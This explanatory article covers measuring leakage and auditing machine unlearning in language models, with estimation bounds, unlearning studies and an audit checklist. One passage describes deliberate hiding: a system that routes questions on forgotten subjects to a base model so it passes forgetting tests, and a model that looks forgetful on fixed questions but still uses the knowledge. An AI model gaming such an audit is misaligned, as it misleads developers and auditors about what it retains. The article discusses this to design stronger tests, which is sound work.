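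Researchers in quantitative information flow have developed corrections for the bias in estimates of mutual information. *Hybrid Statistical Estimation of Mutual Information and its Application to Information Flow*, by Biondi, Kawamoto and colleagues, provides one such correction and a confidence interval. Its method calculates some parts of a system exactly and samples only the rest, which gives more accurate results for the same number of samples. A developer could do something similar by reading the probabilities of one-token answers and sampling only the longer replies.

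*Statistical Estimation of Min-Entropy Leakage* (Chothia and Kawamoto, 2014) gives a confidence interval for min-entropy leakage, based on a chi-squared test. The test requires at least four-fifths of the combinations of secret and reply to have an expected count of five or more. With twelve cities and twelve possible replies, an expected count of five for every combination requires 720 replies in total. With 1,000 equally likely possible replies, it requires 60,000. The interval covers error in both directions, but Chothia and Kawamoto had not yet found a way to remove the upward bias from the estimate.

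The developer can avoid the bias by splitting the data, using half of the replies to choose the attacker's best guess for each reply and the other half to measure how often those guesses are right. The result is a fair estimate of one attack's success rate, though the best possible attack may do better.

### Why rare cases dominate

Rare events can also make an estimate far too low. Suppose a model prints a six-digit code once in 1,000 replies and refuses otherwise. Its min-entropy leakage is about 10 bits, all from those rare replies. 82% of the time, the code would not appear in a test of 200 replies, and the estimate would be zero.

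Maximal leakage can also be hard to estimate when one value of the secret is rare. A model might give everyone the same reply, except that it uses a different phrase for people with a condition that affects one person in 10,000. Its maximal leakage is 1 bit, because the measure gives the rare value of the secret as much weight as the common one. But a developer who tests people at random would need about 30,000 people for a 95% chance of including at least one with the condition.

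Issa and colleagues prove that this problem is unavoidable. If θ is the probability of the rarest value of the secret, the number of samples needed to estimate maximal leakage grows at least as fast as:

number of possible replies / (θ × log (number of possible replies))

No number of samples is enough without a known minimum for θ. The developer can avoid this problem by choosing the secrets, as in the experiment with twelve copies, where every city has a probability of 1/12. Sorting free-text replies into a few categories reduces the number of samples needed, but it can hide leakage because the attacker sees the full text.

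Hidden states have too many possible values to count. Probes and InfoNCE, the score that Jeon and colleagues used, give only lower bounds on the mutual information. InfoNCE can't exceed the logarithm of the number of examples compared at a time, so its maximum with groups of eight is 3 bits.

Upper bounds of this type exist too. For any fixed distribution q over observations:

I(S;Y) ≤ average over secrets of KL(P(Y|S) ‖ q)

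The limit on what a flattened output can leak is the case where q is even. But the developer must know the exact probability of each observation for each secret, which is possible for a single output token but usually not for hidden states or weights.

### The restoration study

Another approach is to test whether the unlearned model behaves like one that never learned the facts. In July 2026, Yang and Yeung examined how well such tests work. They used nine small open models from five families, each with five random seeds, for 45 combinations. In each combination, a model learned eight invented facts, four to forget and four to keep. A reference model went through the same training without the four facts to forget. Yang and Yeung then produced 820 unlearned models in total and tested them on paraphrases not used in training or unlearning.

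A common test compares an unlearned model with the reference on the wordings used in training. Models that did well on this test still retained the facts when tested on paraphrases. Their loss there was 2.82 nats below the never-learned level, so the supposedly forgotten answers were typically about 17 times more likely than they would be for a model that had never learned them.

Retrained models also differ from each other. When Yang and Yeung retrained the reference model, 90% of facts shifted by less than 0.93 nats in the median family, a factor of about 2.5. Across families, this figure ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats. A developer with only one retrained model can't tell whether a gap of this size on a single fact comes from unlearning or from chance.

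Yang and Yeung's test for retained knowledge compares the forgotten facts with extra facts that no model ever learned. For each fact, it measures how far the unlearned model's loss has moved from that of the base model, which had learned neither set. The unlearned model fails if the values are systematically lower for the forgotten facts than for the never-learned ones.

The test can only work with enough facts. With m forgotten facts and n never-learned controls, the most extreme result puts all the forgotten facts at the bottom of the ranking. By chance, this happens once in C(m+n, m) times, the number of ways to choose m items from m + n. If the developer tests K models and wants an overall error rate of at most α, no model can fail unless:

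C(m+n, m) ≥ K/α

With 20 models and a 5% error rate, the right-hand side is 400. With four forgotten facts and four controls, the left-hand side is only 70, so every model passes, however much it remembers. Using 16 controls instead raises the left-hand side to 4,845. In the study, this change alone increased the number of rejected models from 0 to 498 out of 820. Adding controls takes little work because nobody has to train the model on them.

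Passing the test is still weak evidence of forgetting. Only 28% of the 322 models that passed were within 0.93 nats of the never-learned level. On TOFU, the test was too strict and rejected every unlearned model. A model retrained without TOFU's forgotten authors can partly work out the answers from the retained authors, so brand-new questions set the baseline too low.

Yang and Yeung also had trouble with fixed thresholds. They first allowed at most 0.5 nats of damage to retained facts and set a similar limit on a test that retrained the model on the forgotten facts, but the reference itself met all the criteria in only one of the 45 combinations. After they reset the thresholds to match the reference and its natural variation, 38 of the 820 models passed, from 15 combinations.

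No test that only examines a model's outputs can rule out deliberate hiding. Someone could build a system that sends any question about a forgotten subject to the base model and everything else to the original. Yang and Yeung tried this, and their test for retained knowledge caught the system in 35 of 45 cases, because the two models treated unfamiliar facts slightly differently, but missed it in the other ten. More generally, a model could appear to have forgotten a subject on any fixed list of questions and still use the knowledge to answer others. Yang and Yeung therefore limit their method to developers who aren't trying to beat the test.

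### Checking the test itself

A test can also fail a model that has forgotten. In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) fine-tuned two small language models on 1,000 records, then retrained them without 200 of those records. A membership test should not be able to distinguish the 200 from other unseen records, so its AUROC should be close to 0.5. On a benchmark of book passages, the retrained models scored 0.12 and 0.26, partly because the benchmark's "unseen" passages came from different books and the test detected that difference. When Gulati and Wunder compared the 200 records with unused ones from the same source, the score of 0.26 rose to 0.52. They did not repeat the 0.12 comparison this way.

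Some of the measured changes had nothing to do with deletion. On a benchmark of paper abstracts, an ordinary update with 200 new records shifted the model's loss on the forget set by 13% as much as retraining did. The membership score was near 0.5 for several settings of gradient ascent, but perplexity on the retained data had risen at least 12-fold. With another setting, the averages over three runs met the limits for both targeted forgetting and general damage, but only one of the three models met both limits.

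Software errors can look like forgetting too. Kaleem found that an earlier version of his code misplaced words when it ran GPT-2 on several prompts at once. With this error, a model that had learned every fact seemed to have learned only 38% of those it was later meant to forget. The figure rose to 100% after he fixed the code. Feng and Stiller found that running prompts in batches instead of one at a time changed one of 48 verdicts.

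### An audit checklist

1. State the secret, the attacker's view, the reference and both budgets. Fix the prompts, sampling settings and thresholds before looking at any results.
2. Run each test on the original model, several retrained models and a model that only hides the answers. A test that passes the last of these can't support a claim that no trace remains.
3. Calculate what a perfect result would prove, and whether the test has enough facts for any model to fail.
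4. Use prompts and paraphrases that played no part in unlearning, and run a sample of them one at a time.
5. Look for answers that are less likely than in the retrained models, as well as answers that are more likely.
6. Choose the attack on one group of people and measure its success on another.
7. Apply every criterion to the exact copy of the model that will be released.
8. Report the worst result for any one person next to the average. If any attack recovers a secret more often than the claim allows, withdraw the claim.

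### A claim that tests can support

Kaleem's 48 people are too few for a strong claim about birth cities. If an attacker names the right city for four of them, exactly the rate expected from blind guessing, the 95% upper limit on the attacker's success rate is still 18%. Lowering the limit to 10% would take about 900 people.

Suppose a developer repeats the experiment with 960 forgotten people whose cities are assigned at random, and the attacker is right about 80 of them. The developer could then write:

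> We removed the birth cities of a set of invented people from this model. An attacker who sees only sampled text can draw 128 replies per person with the published prompts and settings, then use the published rule to pick one of twelve cities. This attack picks the right city at most 10% of the time on average (95% confidence), compared with 8.3% for a blind guess. The claim does not cover other prompts or guessing rules, or attackers who can see output probabilities, the weights or earlier versions of the model. It also does not cover whether an attacker can learn the wording of the training text, or who was in the training data or removed from it.

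The limit applies to the attacker's guess, so it would also catch a model that reveals the city by never naming it, provided the published guessing rule checks for this. The developer would need a proof, such as a certificate for the weights, to extend the claim to every possible guessing rule.
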